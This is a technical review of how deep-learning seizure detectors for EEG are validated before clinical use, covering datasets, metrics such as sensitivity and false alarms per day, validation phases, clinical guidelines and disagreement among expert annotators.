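# Validating Deep-Learning Seizure Detectors on EEG Before Clinical Use

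## What a seizure detector does and the terms used to judge it

A seizure detector is a program that takes an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and marks the stretches it classifies as epileptic seizures. Most recent detectors are deep neural networks trained on recordings that experts have marked by hand. Their developers tend to publish high scores, but the scores tend to drop sharply when an independent group runs the test. For example, *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection* (Dan, Shahbazinia et al., 2026) reports that the best of 28 entries in the 2025 SzCORE challenge found 37% of the seizures in recordings that no entrant had seen, and that only 29% of its detections were real seizures.

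### What a seizure looks like on scalp EEG

Scalp EEG measures voltages of some tens of microvolts through electrodes that a technician fixes to the head. Hospitals mostly follow the 10-20 system, a standard map of electrode positions, and detectors commonly use 19 of these positions. A voltage is a difference between two points, so the software computes each channel by subtracting one electrode's signal from its neighbour's, or the average of all electrodes from each one. For example, the channel F7–T3 is the voltage over the left frontal region minus the voltage over the left temporal region.

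In a healthy adult who is awake, the channels show steady, low waves, mostly between 8 and 30 cycles per second (hertz). A seizure replaces them with larger, more regular waves. *Annotation Guidelines for NEDC's EEG Corpora* (Melles, Oymann and colleagues, 2026), the manual for annotators at Temple University in Philadelphia, describes the typical pattern as a spike, a deflection of a tenth of a second or less, followed by a slow wave. The pattern repeats about two to ten times a second. As the seizure evolves, surrounding channels take on the same rhythm, and the waves grow taller and slower.

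The Temple annotators label a discharge as a seizure only if it lasts at least ten seconds, or more than three seconds for an absence seizure, a brief lapse of attention that mostly affects children. If the discharge stops for more than three seconds and resumes, they count two seizures. They exclude the slow waves that often follow a seizure, although these also look abnormal.

Electrodes pick up any voltage that reaches the skin, including voltage from muscles. Chewing causes bursts on several channels at once, and shivering causes a sustained run of sharp activity. A loose electrode can "pop", causing mirror-image spikes in the channels that share it. Like seizures, such artefacts can be sharp and rhythmic, spread over many channels and last for several seconds. Some normal brain activity can also look like a seizure. Melles and colleagues warn that this can happen when vertex waves, which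 are ordinary sleep waves, come in runs in children and young adults.

A human reader can see on the video that the patient is eating, but a detector that takes only EEG has no video to help it recognise artefacts. Sverrisson and Guðmundsson (2026) note in *LookAroundNet* that home recordings contain more muscle and electrode artefacts than clinical ones, and that removing them from home recordings is difficult.

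### From the recording to the alarm

SeizureTransformer, which won the 2025 challenge, is a convenient example of how a detector works, because Wu, Zhao and Yener (2025), in *SeizureTransformer*, spell out each step. Their software first resamples the recording to 256 values per second and rescales every channel to a common size. It then filters out everything below 0.5 and above 120 hertz, along with narrow bands at 1 hertz, which they associate with the heartbeat, and 60 hertz, the hum of the power line. (The hum is at 60 hertz in the United States and 50 in Europe, so a filter written for one continent's recordings lets the other's hum through.)

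Next the software cuts the signal into 60-second windows, each with 15,360 time steps on 19 channels. For each time step, the network estimates the probability that a seizure is under way. The software labels steps above 80% "seizure" and the rest "no seizure". It then removes isolated blips, fills short gaps, and finally discards any block too short to matter clinically. The output is a list of events, each with a start and an end.

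Many other detectors slide a window along the recording and produce one probability for each window. LookAroundNet classifies 16 seconds at a time, and in its main configuration the network also receives the 32 seconds before and the 32 seconds after. The window moves forward two seconds at a time, so eight windows cover any given moment, and the software averages their outputs. If five of the eight give 0.95 and three give 0.60, the average is 0.82. Sverrisson and Guðmundsson set the alarm threshold at 0.85, so that moment would not count as seizure, though it would at a threshold of 0.80.

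These last steps are easy to overlook because they involve no learning, yet they can determine which seizures a detector is able to find. In *SeizeIT2*, Bhagubai, Chatzichristos and colleagues (2025) classify two-second windows and raise an alarm only when at least eight out of ten one-second segments are classified as seizure. This rule suppresses brief false alarms, but it will also hardly ever fire for the shortest seizures in their data, which last three seconds. A published score therefore applies to the network combined with its filters, threshold and clean-up rules, and a hospital that changes any of them is using a different detector.

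A detector's design also depends on its intended use. A live detector runs during the recording and alerts staff, typically in an epilepsy monitoring unit (EMU), a ward where patients spend days under video and EEG monitoring so that doctors can capture their seizures. An offline detector runs afterwards and shows the doctor which stretches to read. Offline detection is technically easier because the software can use the whole recording. LookAroundNet, for example, uses 32 seconds of EEG from after the segment it is classifying. This is not a problem offline, but in live use it would delay every alarm by at least 32 seconds, and the average seizure in the SeizeIT2 dataset lasts 58 seconds.

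In offline review, a detector mostly saves time. Melles and colleagues estimate that a trained annotator reviews about five hours of EEG per hour of work, so a four-day recording takes about 19 hours. Wu and colleagues' network processes an hour of EEG in four seconds.

Detectors also differ in whose seizures they are meant to find. A subject-independent model has to work on patients it was not trained on. A personalised model is trained on one patient's earlier recordings to detect that patient's later seizures. This is an easier task, because one person's seizures often resemble each other, but it requires recordings of that patient's seizures for training. *SzCORE* (Dan, Pale and colleagues, 2024), the scoring framework behind the challenge, tests personalised models only on patients with at least three recorded seizures. A new patient on the first night of monitoring has no recorded seizures,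 so nearly every detector a hospital might use on arrival is subject-independent.

### Training, validation and test data

Developers divide their recordings into three parts. They use the training data to set the network's internal weights, and the validation data to make choices that training does not, such as when to stop and where to put the threshold. Sverrisson and Guðmundsson, for example, raised their threshold from 0.5 to 0.85 after seeing that a higher one gave fewer false alarms and a better overall balance on their validation patients. The test data are used last, and they give a fair measure of performance only if nobody has used them to make any choice. Temple's public dataset comes in three such parts, with 578, 53 and 43 patients in the current release, and its makers tell users never to tune anything on the third.

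When there are few patients, a fixed test set wastes data and gives an unreliable estimate of performance, so developers usually use cross-validation instead. With 40 patients and five folds, the developer trains on 32 patients and tests on the other 8 in each of five rounds, rotating the groups so that each patient is tested once. The published score is the average over the five rounds. In the extreme case, each round tests on only one patient. Within each round, all of a patient's recordings must be in the same group, either training or test. Otherwise, leakage from training into testing inflates the score.

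The averaged score from five-fold cross-validation describes five different models, none of which is the one a hospital would eventually install, since that model is usually trained on all the patients. Dan and colleagues consider cross-validation a fair check during development but want large independent datasets for judging real-world use.

The order of the data also matters for personalised models, because a model should not be trained on data recorded after the hour it is tested on. The SzCORE procedure trains on the first five hours or more of a patient's recording, including at least one seizure, and tests on the following hour. It then adds that hour to the training data, tests on the next, and repeats this until the recording ends.

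### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Every score is based on comparing the detector's output with the reference standard, the seizure markings of human experts. Suppose ten patients each have two days of EEG, and the experts mark 50 seizures across all the recordings. The detector produces 60 detections, 30 of which each match a different marked seizure.

| | Experts marked a seizure | Experts marked no seizure |
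|---|---|---|
| Detector marked a seizure | 30 (true positives) | 30 (false positives) |
| Detector marked no seizure | 20 (false negatives) | no natural count |

Sensitivity, which many machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of reference seizures that the detector finds, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Precision is the share of detections that match a reference seizure, here 30 of 60, or 50%. False alarms per day is the number of unmatched detections divided by the patient-days of recording, here 30 divided by 20, or 1.5.

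The F1 score is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision. For a sensitivity of 60% and a precision of 50%, it is 2 × 0.60 × 0.50 / (0.60 + 0.50), or about 55%. The harmonic mean is used because it stays close to the lower of the two values. One entry in the 2025 challenge found 99% of the seizures but had a precision of 1%, with 290 false alarms per patient per day. Its F1 score is 2%, whereas the ordinary average of its sensitivity and precision is 50%.

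A less obvious weakness of precision and F1 is that they depend on how often the patients have seizures. The imaginary patients above average 2.5 seizures a day. If the same detector, with 60% sensitivity and 1.5 false alarms a day, is used on patients who have one seizure every four days, it makes 0.15 correct detections a day against 1.5 false ones. Precision falls to 9% and F1 to about 16%, while sensitivity and false alarms per day stay the same. Comparing F1 scores from two datasets is therefore not very informative unless the seizure rates are similar.

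Accuracy is the share of all judgements that are correct. Specificity, a standard measure in medical testing, is the share of non-seizure material that the detector correctly leaves unmarked. Both need the bottom right cell of the table. That cell can't be filled sensibly when the unit is a whole seizure, because nobody can say how many separate "non-seizures" a quiet night contains. It can be filled by counting seconds or windows, but then the non-seizure material far outnumbers everything else in the table.

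In SeizeIT1, a public dataset from Leuven, seizures take up 0.08% of the recording time by Sverrisson and Guðmundsson's count. A program that never marks anything would score 99.92% for accuracy and 100% for specificity on it. At that seizure rate, a day of recording contains about 69 seconds of seizure. A detector that catches all of them and has a specificity of 99% would also falsely mark roughly 860 seconds, 1% of the rest of the day. If each false detection lasts ten seconds, staff get 86 false alarms per patient per day. The SzCORE framework leaves out accuracy and specificity for these reasons.

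### The public datasets

Nearly all published detectors are trained or evaluated on a handful of public datasets. The last column of the table gives the number of seizures divided by recording time.

| Dataset | Patients | Hours | Seizures | Seizures per 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHB-MIT | 23 | 982 | 198 | 4.8 |
| TUH EEG Seizure Corpus, v2.0.0 | 675 | 1,476 | 4,029 | 66 |
| TUH EEG Seizure Corpus, v2.0.6 (April 2026) | 674 | 1,475 | 2,664 | 43 |
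| Siena | 14 | 128 | 47 | 8.8 |
| SeizeIT1 | 42 | 4,211 | 182 | 1.0 |
| SeizeIT2 | 125 | 11,640 | 886 | 1.8 |

CHB-MIT is the oldest, and its files have kept the same version number since 2010. All its patients were children or young people at one Boston hospital, whose doctors had withdrawn their seizure medication to see whether surgery might help. Guttag notes in *CHB-MIT Scalp EEG Database* (2010) that cases 1 and 21 are the same girl, recorded a year and a half apart, so dividing the data by case number can put her in both the training and test sets.

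The Temple corpus (TUH) has by far the most patients, but its seizure count depends on the release. Many papers, and EPFL's project website, *SzCORE framework for validation of epileptic seizure detection algorithms*, still give the figure of about 4,000. The Temple team re-annotated the recordings in March 2026. Picone's 2025 notes to the *TUH EEG Seizure Corpus* give totals of 3,964 seizures lasting 75 hours, and Picone's 2026 notes give 2,664 seizures lasting 47 hours, in practically the same recordings. With a third fewer seizures marked, scores against the old and new annotations are not comparable.

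The corpus has other limitations. Trained undergraduates marked the recordings using the EEG alone. The compilers also chose files that were likely to contain seizures according to clinical notes or earlier detection software. As a result, seizures that both had missed were less likely to be included, and seizures are far more frequent in the corpus than on a ward.

Siena's weakness is its small size. Detecting one more or one fewer of its 47 seizures changes sensitivity by about two percentage points. Its 14 adults were also told to stay in bed as much as possible, which reduces movement artefacts.

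SeizeIT1 comes closest to the long, mostly uneventful recordings of a monitoring unit, but its 42 adults were all candidates for surgery at one hospital. According to *SeizFt*, a study that trained a detector on SeizeIT1, 91% of the seizures began in the temporal or fronto-temporal region, so a good score on this dataset mainly reflects performance on one kind of epilepsy.

SeizeIT2 covers five European centres and has more hours of recording than the other datasets combined, but its signal comes from only two channels on a small wearable device behind the ears. Doctors marked the seizures using full scalp EEG and video taken at the same time, so some of the marked seizures leave no visible trace in the wearable's signal. The dataset has 886 seizures according to the preprint and 883 according to the journal version, both by Bhagubai and colleagues. All the patients have focal epilepsy, in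 which seizures start in one part of the brain, and all had at least one seizure while under observation.

CHB-MIT, Siena and SeizeIT1 also contain only people with known seizures. The Temple corpus is the exception, since 436 of its 674 patients have no marked seizure in the current release. But it averages little more than two hours of EEG per patient, too little to show how many false alarms a detector would raise over several days of monitoring a patient who turns out to have no seizures.

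## Stating the clinical use and the evidence it requires

Two hours of EEG per patient may be enough to validate software that helps a doctor read short outpatient recordings, but not a bedside alarm. So before choosing data or scores, a developer should write down the intended use: which patients, which electrodes, whether the software runs live or offline, who acts on its output, and the consequences of a missed seizure or a false alarm. Bruno, Böttcher and colleagues (2021), in *Wearable devices for seizure detection*, drew on the experience of four epilepsy centres and advise researchers to state the aim early, because it determines whom they recruit, which sensors they use and how they label the recordings.

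Changing any one of these items, such as the electrodes, can change the result a great deal. *Seizure Detection Devices* (Baumgartner, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 54 patients with focal epilepsy in which human readers who saw only the signals from electrodes behind the ears found 66% of the seizures, and software using the same electrodes found 64%. A better network would probably not find many of the remaining seizures, since the readers could not see them either.

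Where the detector will be used matters too. In another study from the same review, a two-channel device worn behind the ears detected 52% of focal seizures in 16 hospital patients and 23% in 16 patients at home, with more than seven false alarms an hour in both groups. The researchers attributed the weak results at home to artefacts and poor signal.

In *Seizure detection using wearable electrocardiogram connected to a smartphone*, Jeppesen, Christensen and colleagues (2025) tested a detector that uses the heartbeat. They limited their claim to patients whose heart rate rose by more than 50 beats a minute in their first recorded seizure. Of the 36 patients who had seizures, 17 met that condition, and the device detected 38 of their 42 seizures (90%). This result gives no grounds for expecting 90% detection across all 36 patients.

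### Five uses and the errors that matter in each

The table compares five common uses. Its third column lists the error to keep lowest if the developer can't keep both low.

| Use | Who acts on the output | Error that matters most | Measure to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live alarm in an EMU | Ward staff, within seconds | A missed or late alarm while the patient is alone | Sensitivity and delay from seizure onset, with false alarms per day |
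| Offline review support | The doctor who reads the EEG later | A missed seizure, because the doctor may never open that stretch | Sensitivity per seizure and per patient, and the share of the recording left to read |
| Intensive-care monitoring | Intensive-care staff and an EEG reader, who may be off site | Missed long or repeated seizures in a patient who shows no outward signs | Minutes of seizure per hour compared with the experts' count, and delay |
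| Neonatal monitoring | Staff deciding whether to give a baby seizure drugs | A missed seizure, since newborns often show no outward signs | Share of babies with seizures whom the detector identifies, and false alarms in babies without seizures |
| Home recording | A relative at night, or a doctor who checks seizure counts weeks later | For an alarm, a missed convulsion; for a count, false detections | Sensitivity and false alarms per day measured at home, and hours of usable signal |

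The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on the clinical use. Baumgartner and colleagues report on a wearable EEG detector for absence seizures, tested in 12 patients, that raised 0.91 false alarms an hour, or about 22 a day. That rate would be intolerable for a bedside alarm, but the detector was still useful for speeding up EEG review. A reader who checked only the stretches marked by the software found 83% of the seizures, against 81% when reading the whole recording blind. Reading a day of EEG took five to ten minutes instead of one to two hours.

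Patients and their families also weigh missed seizures and false alarms differently. Van Westrhenen (2023), in *Uncovering the value of autonomic signs and seizure detection in epilepsy care*, surveyed 49 parents of children with epilepsy and found that they preferred extra false alarms to missed seizures, especially if their child seldom had seizures. According to *The Challenging Path to Developing a Mobile Health Device for Epilepsy* (2021), a review of wearable devices, patients in several surveys wanted more than 90% of seizures detected and less than one false alarm a day.

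A developer who has tested a detector on adults needs a new test before claiming that it works in newborns. *Ictal autonomic changes as a tool for seizure detection* (van Westrhenen, De Cooman and colleagues, 2018) reviewed detectors that rely on heart rate, sweating and similar signals, and excluded studies done only in newborns because seizures and bodily responses differ so much at that age.

### The five phases of validation

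*Standards for testing and clinical validation of seizure detection devices* (Beniczky and Ryvlin, 2018) proposes grading the strength of a study's evidence on four features. *Subjects* covers the number of patients with seizures and the number of seizures they had. *Recordings* covers whether the study uses standard hospital equipment or the dedicated device, whether it records continuously, and whether more than one hospital takes part. *Data analysis and alarms* covers whether the researchers fixed the algorithm and its threshold beforehand, whether they trained and tested on the same data, and whether detection ran in real time. The *reference standard* is best when experts read video and EEG together. The grades place a study in one of five phases.

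| Phase | Purpose | What the study involves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First work on a new method | Existing recordings are enough |
| 1 | Proof of principle | Recordings from patients, often few, on standard equipment or a prototype; researchers may still be adjusting the algorithm |
| 2 | Test of a dedicated device | More patients, on the equipment meant for the job; the analysis may run afterwards, with the threshold still open |
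| 3 | Confirmation of safety and accuracy | At least 20 patients with seizures and 30 seizures, several hospitals, continuous recording, a dedicated device, a fixed algorithm and threshold, live detection, and expert reading of video or video-EEG |
| 4 | Use in the field | Patients use the device at home, and researchers study how practical and reliable it is |

The phase 3 minimum of 30 seizures from 20 patients is modest. A detector that finds 27 of 30 seizures has a sensitivity of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the result, runs from about 73% to 98%. The interval is wider if a few patients supply most of the seizures. Even this minimum is hard to reach. Jeppesen and colleagues recruited 111 patients at two Danish hospitals over two and a half years, used the first ten to set up the system, and ended with 42 seizures to analyse. Those seizures came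 from 17 patients, so the study reaches the required 20 only if it also counts patients who had seizures but for whom the device was not intended.

A fixed algorithm can still adapt to each patient, as long as the developer fixes the rule for adapting. Jeppesen and colleagues set each patient's threshold at 105% of the highest non-seizure value in the first 24 hours and evaluated the device only on later data.

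Most published work is at the low end of the scale. Van Westrhenen and colleagues applied the 2018 standards to 21 studies and rated three as phase 0, seventeen as phase 1 and one as phase 2. Researchers had trained and tested on the same dataset in ten studies, and had fixed the algorithm or threshold in advance in only four. A larger sample did not guarantee a higher rating. One of the phase 0 studies had 81 patients and 241 seizures, but its researchers had analysed stored recordings without video.

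In a typical deep-learning study, researchers train a network on some of the patients in CHB-MIT or the Temple corpus and test it offline on the rest. The recordings come from standard hospital equipment, nobody receives an alarm, and the researchers often choose the detection threshold in the same experiment. Such a study is phase 0, or phase 1 on a generous reading, however many hours of EEG it uses. The 2025 SzCORE challenge was a stricter test because it used unseen recordings, but the software still processed stored files instead of live signals. That difference matters a lot for a bedside alarm, but less for offline review software, which also processes stored files in practice.

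A trial's phase indicates how far a hospital can trust its result, but a high-phase trial may still show poor performance. Japaridze and colleagues ran a phase 3 trial, *Automated Detection of Absence Seizures Using a Wearable EEG Device* (2022), of a neural network that reads a single EEG channel from a headband. Baumgartner and colleagues report that in 102 patients the network had an average sensitivity of 79% per patient and 0.53 false alarms an hour, or nearly 13 a day. About 65% of the patients had no false alarms, so the others must have averaged roughly 1.5 an hour.

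### What the 2021 guideline accepted

The International League Against Epilepsy and the International Federation of Clinical Neurophysiology have used the phase scale to decide what doctors should recommend. Their working group's paper, *Automated seizure detection using wearable devices* (Beniczky, Wiebe and colleagues, 2021), covers the literature up to October 2019 and includes 28 studies of phase 2 or above. It counts phase 3 as high-level evidence and phase 2 as moderate.

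Only tonic-clonic seizures, in which the body stiffens and then jerks, had phase 3 evidence. They are also the most dangerous kind, because they are the main risk factor for sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP). Three studies covered them, using devices that measured wrist movement, muscle activity, or movement together with heart rate, rather than EEG. The group reported 880 seizures in 68 patients, with a sensitivity of 90–96% and 0.2 to 0.7 false alarms a day.

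Those totals are weaker evidence than they seem. One study, of the device that combined movement and heart rate, contributed 809 of the 880 seizures, from 28 patients. The device detected 81% of all tonic-clonic seizures, but the median patient had 96% detected, and the guideline's range of 90–96% uses the median. The overall rate can be this much lower than the median when the device misses many seizures in a few patients who have a lot of them. Fourteen of the patients had also taken part in an earlier study of the same method, which the researchers called an important limitation because one person's seizures tend to look alike.

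The group recommended validated devices for tonic-clonic seizures when there are serious safety concerns, especially for people who sleep alone, provided that someone can reach them within five minutes. The time limit matters because, as Van Westrhenen and colleagues note, SUDEP usually occurs several minutes after a convulsive seizure (average 10, range 2 to 17). The group graded its recommendation "weak/conditional" because it was unsure whether alarms improve patients' lives. One home study suggested fewer injuries, but no study had shown fewer deaths.

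For all other seizure types, the group recommended against clinical use for the time being. The evidence came from eight phase 2 studies, with sensitivities of 32–90% and 0.7 to 65 false alarms a day. The group also declined to endorse wearables for counting seizures, since false alarms inflate the count. If a patient has one seizure a week and the device raises one false alarm every two days, the weekly count is four or five. If the patient becomes more active and the false alarms double, the count rises to eight, and a doctor might increase the medication even though the patient is having no more seizures than before.

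The working group suggested updating the guideline about every two years. Baumgartner and colleagues describe a later search, up to August 2023, that found four more phase 3 studies, including the headband trial, and 24 more phase 2 studies. The reviewers who did that search concluded that the recommendations would stay the same. Two publications from 2026 also cover wearables. *Automated seizure detection using wearable devices* is a systematic review that shares the guideline's main title. *The future of epilepsy care in the United Kingdom* is a plan for the use of technology, and its figures for home devices are again strongest for tonic-clonic seizures.

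None of these documents sets a standard for software that reads full scalp EEG in hospital. SzCORE comes closest, but EPFL presents it as a framework for validating algorithms, so it standardises how to test and score a detector. It does not set the score a detector needs to be good enough for patients. A hospital buying EEG software has to borrow the phase scale and choose its own targets.

### How accurate a detector has to be

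Goldenholz, Karoly and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum clinical utility standards for wearable seizure detectors*, used simulation to try to set such targets. They generated realistic seizure histories with a program called CHOCOLATES and treated these as the truth. They then simulated what imperfect detectors, both worn and implanted, would have recorded, varying sensitivity from 0 to 100% and false alarms from 0 to 2 a day. They tested each detector in five uses and compared the outcomes.

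| Simulated use | Finding |
|---|---|
| Drug trials | Efficient over a wide range of accuracy; less accurate devices slightly changed which patients were enrolled, so higher sensitivity and fewer false alarms were better |
| Adjusting medication in clinic | Similar results over a wide range of sensitivity and false alarms |
| Preventing injury | High sensitivity needed; false alarms had little influence |
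| Preventing SUDEP | High sensitivity needed; false alarms had little influence |
| Treating clusters of seizures | High sensitivity needed; false alarms had little influence |

Goldenholz and colleagues set no single pass mark because the accuracy needed depended on the use. Their finding about false alarms covers rates up to two a day, so it can't be assumed to apply to the behind-the-ear device that found 23% of seizures at home, which raised nearly eight false alarms an hour, or more than 180 a day. The simulation also can't show how real relatives behave after a month of broken sleep. The five uses all involve a wearable or implant, so the simulation gives no targets for monitoring units, intensive care or newborns.

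### A model claim

*Prospective Study of a Multimodal Convulsive Seizure Detection Wearable System* shows how a developer can commit to targets in advance. The researchers wanted clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration for a wristband that detects convulsive seizures, so they froze the algorithm and set two conditions. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity had to be above 70%, and false alarms had to stay below two a day. Both conditions applied separately to patients aged 6 to 20 and to those over 20, so good results in one group could not hide poor results in the other.

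Setting the condition on the lower end of the interval forces the developer to collect enough seizures. A detector that finds 18 of 20 seizures fails because its interval starts at about 68%, while one that finds 27 of 30 passes, although both have a sensitivity of 90%. Setting the targets before testing also matters, because Beniczky and colleagues warn that researchers who try several thresholds afterwards may be fitting them to that one set of recordings.

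For EEG software in an EMU, commercial products suggest what is realistic. Baumgartner and colleagues give sensitivities of 84–93% with 1.7 to 5.5 false alarms a day for recent versions, and delays of 20 to 30 seconds for older ones. An alarm after 30 seconds would leave a nurse about half of an average SeizeIT2 seizure. With those figures in mind, a developer might write the following before running any test:

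> The software, version 1.0 with its alarm threshold fixed, detects seizures live in adults being recorded in an epilepsy monitoring unit with 19 scalp electrodes in the 10-20 positions. It is intended for seizures visible in the EEG for at least ten seconds. Each alarm sounds at the nursing station, and a nurse goes to the bed. We will test the software prospectively in at least two hospitals that supplied no training data, until at least 20 patients have had at least 40 seizures between them. It must detect at least 85% of the seizures, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval above 70%. It must raise no more than three false alarms per patient per day, averaged over everyone monitored, including patients without seizures. At least half of all seizures must trigger an alarm within 30 seconds of their onset in the EEG. The claim fails if the software misses any of these targets.

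## Deciding which events count as seizures

A target such as "at least 85% of the seizures" is undefined until the developer settles who decides what counts as a seizure. No laboratory test can confirm whether an event is one. The usual definition requires an evolving discharge of only "several seconds", while Temple's annotators generally require ten. Intensive-care researchers use a stricter definition for unequivocal seizures, which requires generalised spike-waves at three or more a second or any clearly evolving discharge faster than four a second. In *Seizure Detection*, Scheuer, Wilson and colleagues (2021) give both the usual and intensive-care definitions but concede that in practice the reader's rule is "I know it when I see it." A reference standard is therefore a set of opinions, and a detector's score depends on how a study collects and combines them.

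### Collecting the opinions

Scheuer's three experts each spent about 68 hours on 2,805 hours of EEG. In Stevenson, Clancy and colleagues (2015), *Interobserver agreement for neonatal seizure detection using multichannel EEG*, three experts each spent about 120 hours on 4,066 hours of newborn EEG. In both studies the readers worked independently and marked whole recordings rather than preselected clips.

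Neither group of readers had video, which Beniczky and Ryvlin's standards favour. But Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, point out that a comparison between software and people is biased if only the people know the clinical context. Readers need all the available information when the purpose is to learn how many of a patient's seizures a detector misses, but they should get the same signal as the detector when the purpose is to learn whether it identifies seizures on EEG as well as a person does.

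EEG readers should label seizures without seeing the detector's marks. In *Seizure Detection*, hospital staff had first identified the seizure recordings by eye, without detection software. *Feasibility and signal quality of the Minder® implantable continuous EEG monitoring® system*, a 2026 study of an implanted recorder, instead took candidate seizures from patients' reports and from Persyst 14, a commercial seizure detector. Two epileptologists then confirmed or rejected each candidate, and a third settled disputes. This method quickly gathers seizures for comparing two recording systems, which was the study's aim. It could not measure Persyst 14's sensitivity, because the epileptologists never reviewed seizures that the software missed and the patient did not report.

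Marks on the screen also change the reading itself. In *Wearable Reduced-Channel EEG System for Remote Seizure Monitoring*, epileptologists reviewed recordings from 20 patients, half of whom had seizures, with and without a detector's marks. With the marks, their consensus sensitivity rose to 68%, but precision fell to 73%. The readers also agreed less with one another, with a kappa of 0.49. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. It is 0 when readers agree only as often as chance would produce, and 1 when they agree perfectly.)

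### Combining the opinions

| Method | Rule | Effect on the detector's score |
|---|---|---|
| Single reader | One expert's marks are the standard | That reader's slips and habits count as the detector's errors |
| Unanimous vote | An event counts only if every reader marked it; some studies discard disputed stretches | Hard cases disappear |
| Majority vote | An event counts if, say, two of three readers marked it | No data lost, but a seizure that only one reader noticed becomes a false alarm |
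| Joint discussion | Readers look again at disputed stretches and settle on one label | Slow, and a few members can sway the panel |
| Pairwise comparison | The study scores the detector against each reader separately and averages, then does the same for the readers | Disagreement stays visible and supplies a human benchmark, but there is no single list of seizures |

The trouble with consensus is that the seizures everyone agrees on are mostly the obvious ones, which a detector also finds easily. *Real-world evaluation of an automated EEG spike detection software* raises the same objection to consensus labels for spikes. Requiring unanimity can also remove much of the seizure data. Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues (2025), in *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing of Automated Neonatal Seizure Detection*, compared how three experts labelled each moment in two sets of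 newborn recordings. In the Cork set, the experts disagreed on only 1.2% of the recording time, but at least one of them marked seizure for just 2.6% of it, so discarding the disputed parts removes nearly half of the time that anyone marked as seizure. The proportion is about the same in the Helsinki set.

Majority voting second by second can produce more seizures than any reader marked. *Neonatal Seizure Detection Based on Spatiotemporal Feature Decoupling and Domain-Adversarial Learning* uses this method, counting a second as seizure if at least two of three experts marked it. Suppose one reader marks a seizure from second 0 to 40, another from 20 to 60 and the third from 50 to 90. The majority label then contains two seizures, from 20 to 40 and from 50 to 60, although each reader marked only one.

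### How far three experts agreed

Scheuer and colleagues took 100 consecutive recordings from an epilepsy monitoring unit in which hospital staff had found seizures, and added 20 recordings reported as seizure-free. The recordings averaged 23.4 hours. Three board-certified physicians, each with at least three years of practice after fellowship, marked 275, 202 and 270 seizures. Merging the overlapping marks left 411 separate events. Only one reader marked 210 of these (51.1%), two marked 68 (16.5%), and all three marked 133 (32.4%).

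To compare the readers, the researchers treated each one in turn as the reference and counted any overlap as a match. They calculated sensitivity and false alarms for each recording and averaged over the 120 recordings, so that a few patients with many seizures would not dominate the averages.

| Reader or software | Average sensitivity | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 84.9% | 1.0 |
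| Reader B | 73.7% | 0.4 |
| Reader C | 72.5% | 1.0 |
| Persyst 13 | 82.5% | 11.3 |
| Persyst 14 | 78.2% | 1.0 |

The readers' average sensitivity was 77%. Scheuer and colleagues think this is near the top of what ordinary practice achieves, because their readers had no time limit and knew that someone would compare their marks.

The 210 events that only one reader marked could be seizures that the other two missed or harmless patterns that one reader mistook for seizures. A follow-up suggests that many are ambiguous. Castellano, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Expert Agreement on Identification and Characterization of Electrographic Seizures*, cut the 411 events into clips and showed them to 19 epileptologists. For half of the events, no more than about six of the 19 saw a seizure, and for only a quarter did 16 or more see one. Three of the epileptologists had also marked the original recordings,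 and they agreed only weakly to moderately with their own earlier readings (kappas of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.67). Experts are more consistent on broader questions. In *Intra-rater Reliability in EEG Interpretation by Experts*, 13 readers who judged the same EEGs twice gave the same answer 90% of the time on whether an EEG showed any epileptiform abnormality.

More experienced readers did no better in Castellano's study, which fits the explanation in Jing, Ge and colleagues (2023), *Interrater Reliability of Expert Electroencephalographers Identifying Seizures and Rhythmic and Periodic Patterns*. Thirty experts from 18 institutions sorted ten-second stretches of EEG into six categories, one of them "seizure". Pairs of experts chose the same category 52% of the time. Jing and colleagues found that most of the differences between experts could be explained by placing them at different points on a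 single curve that trades missed cases against false ones. The experts were about equally good at telling the patterns apart, but some needed more evidence than others before calling one a seizure, much as detectors can have different alarm thresholds.

### Intensive care and newborns

Agreement is no better in intensive care. In *Diagnostic accuracy between readers for identifying electrographic seizures in critically ill adults* (Tu, Young and colleagues, 2017), five readers marked 74 days of EEG from 50 patients and noted which seizures they considered unequivocal. According to Scheuer's summary, a reader found 75.5% of another's unequivocal seizures but only 34.6% of the equivocal ones. Stevenson's experts agreed more closely on newborns, with a kappa of 0.83 for seizure time, partly because those babies had many seizures.

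| Patients | Study | Readers | Average sensitivity, reader against reader | Extra marks per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in an EMU | Scheuer and colleagues | 3 | 77% | 0.8 |
| Adults in intensive care | Tu and colleagues | 5 | 70% | 2.0 |
| Newborns at risk of brain injury | Stevenson and colleagues | 3 | 78% | 3.4 |

The newborn rate of 3.4 extra marks a day looks the worst, but those babies averaged about 15 seizures a day.

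Most disagreements over newborns involved short or rare seizures. Stevenson's experts disagreed more about seizures under 30 seconds. Excluding these raised their event agreement from 78% to 83% and removed 11% of the seizures. The experts unanimously found seizures in 33 of the 70 babies and no seizures in 28. In seven of the other nine, only one expert saw any seizures, and they totaled less than five minutes per baby. Whether these babies receive a drug might depend on a detector's output.

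A high kappa does not rule out a large difference in seizure counts. *Validation of an automated seizure detection algorithm for term neonates* appears to describe the same 70 babies, but its single reader marked 2,061 seizures, while Stevenson's experts averaged 2,555. That reader's kappa with a colleague was 0.85.

The choice of readers matters most when the condition is rare. Alsherbini and colleagues had five to seven experts read 604 recordings from a ten-electrode headband and decide whether each showed electrographic status epilepticus, which roughly means a seizure lasting ten minutes or seizures filling at least a fifth of an hour. A majority of the full panel found eight cases. Measured against that majority, one reader found one of the eight, while another found all eight but also reported status epilepticus in about 14% of the other recordings. When the researchers took the two-out-of-three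 vote of every possible trio from the panel, the number of cases ranged from 4 to 18. A developer who hires three readers for such a study cannot tell where in that range their count falls.

### How label errors limit the score

Suppose a reader marks 100 seizures in 50 patient-days of EEG, but 15 of them are artefacts and the reader misses ten real seizures. The recordings then contain 95 real seizures, and a perfect detector would mark all of them. Only 85 would match the reader's marks, so the detector's measured sensitivity would be 85%, its precision 89% and its false alarm rate 0.2 a day. Further training, even on better data, could raise that sensitivity only if the detector learned to make the reader's mistakes.

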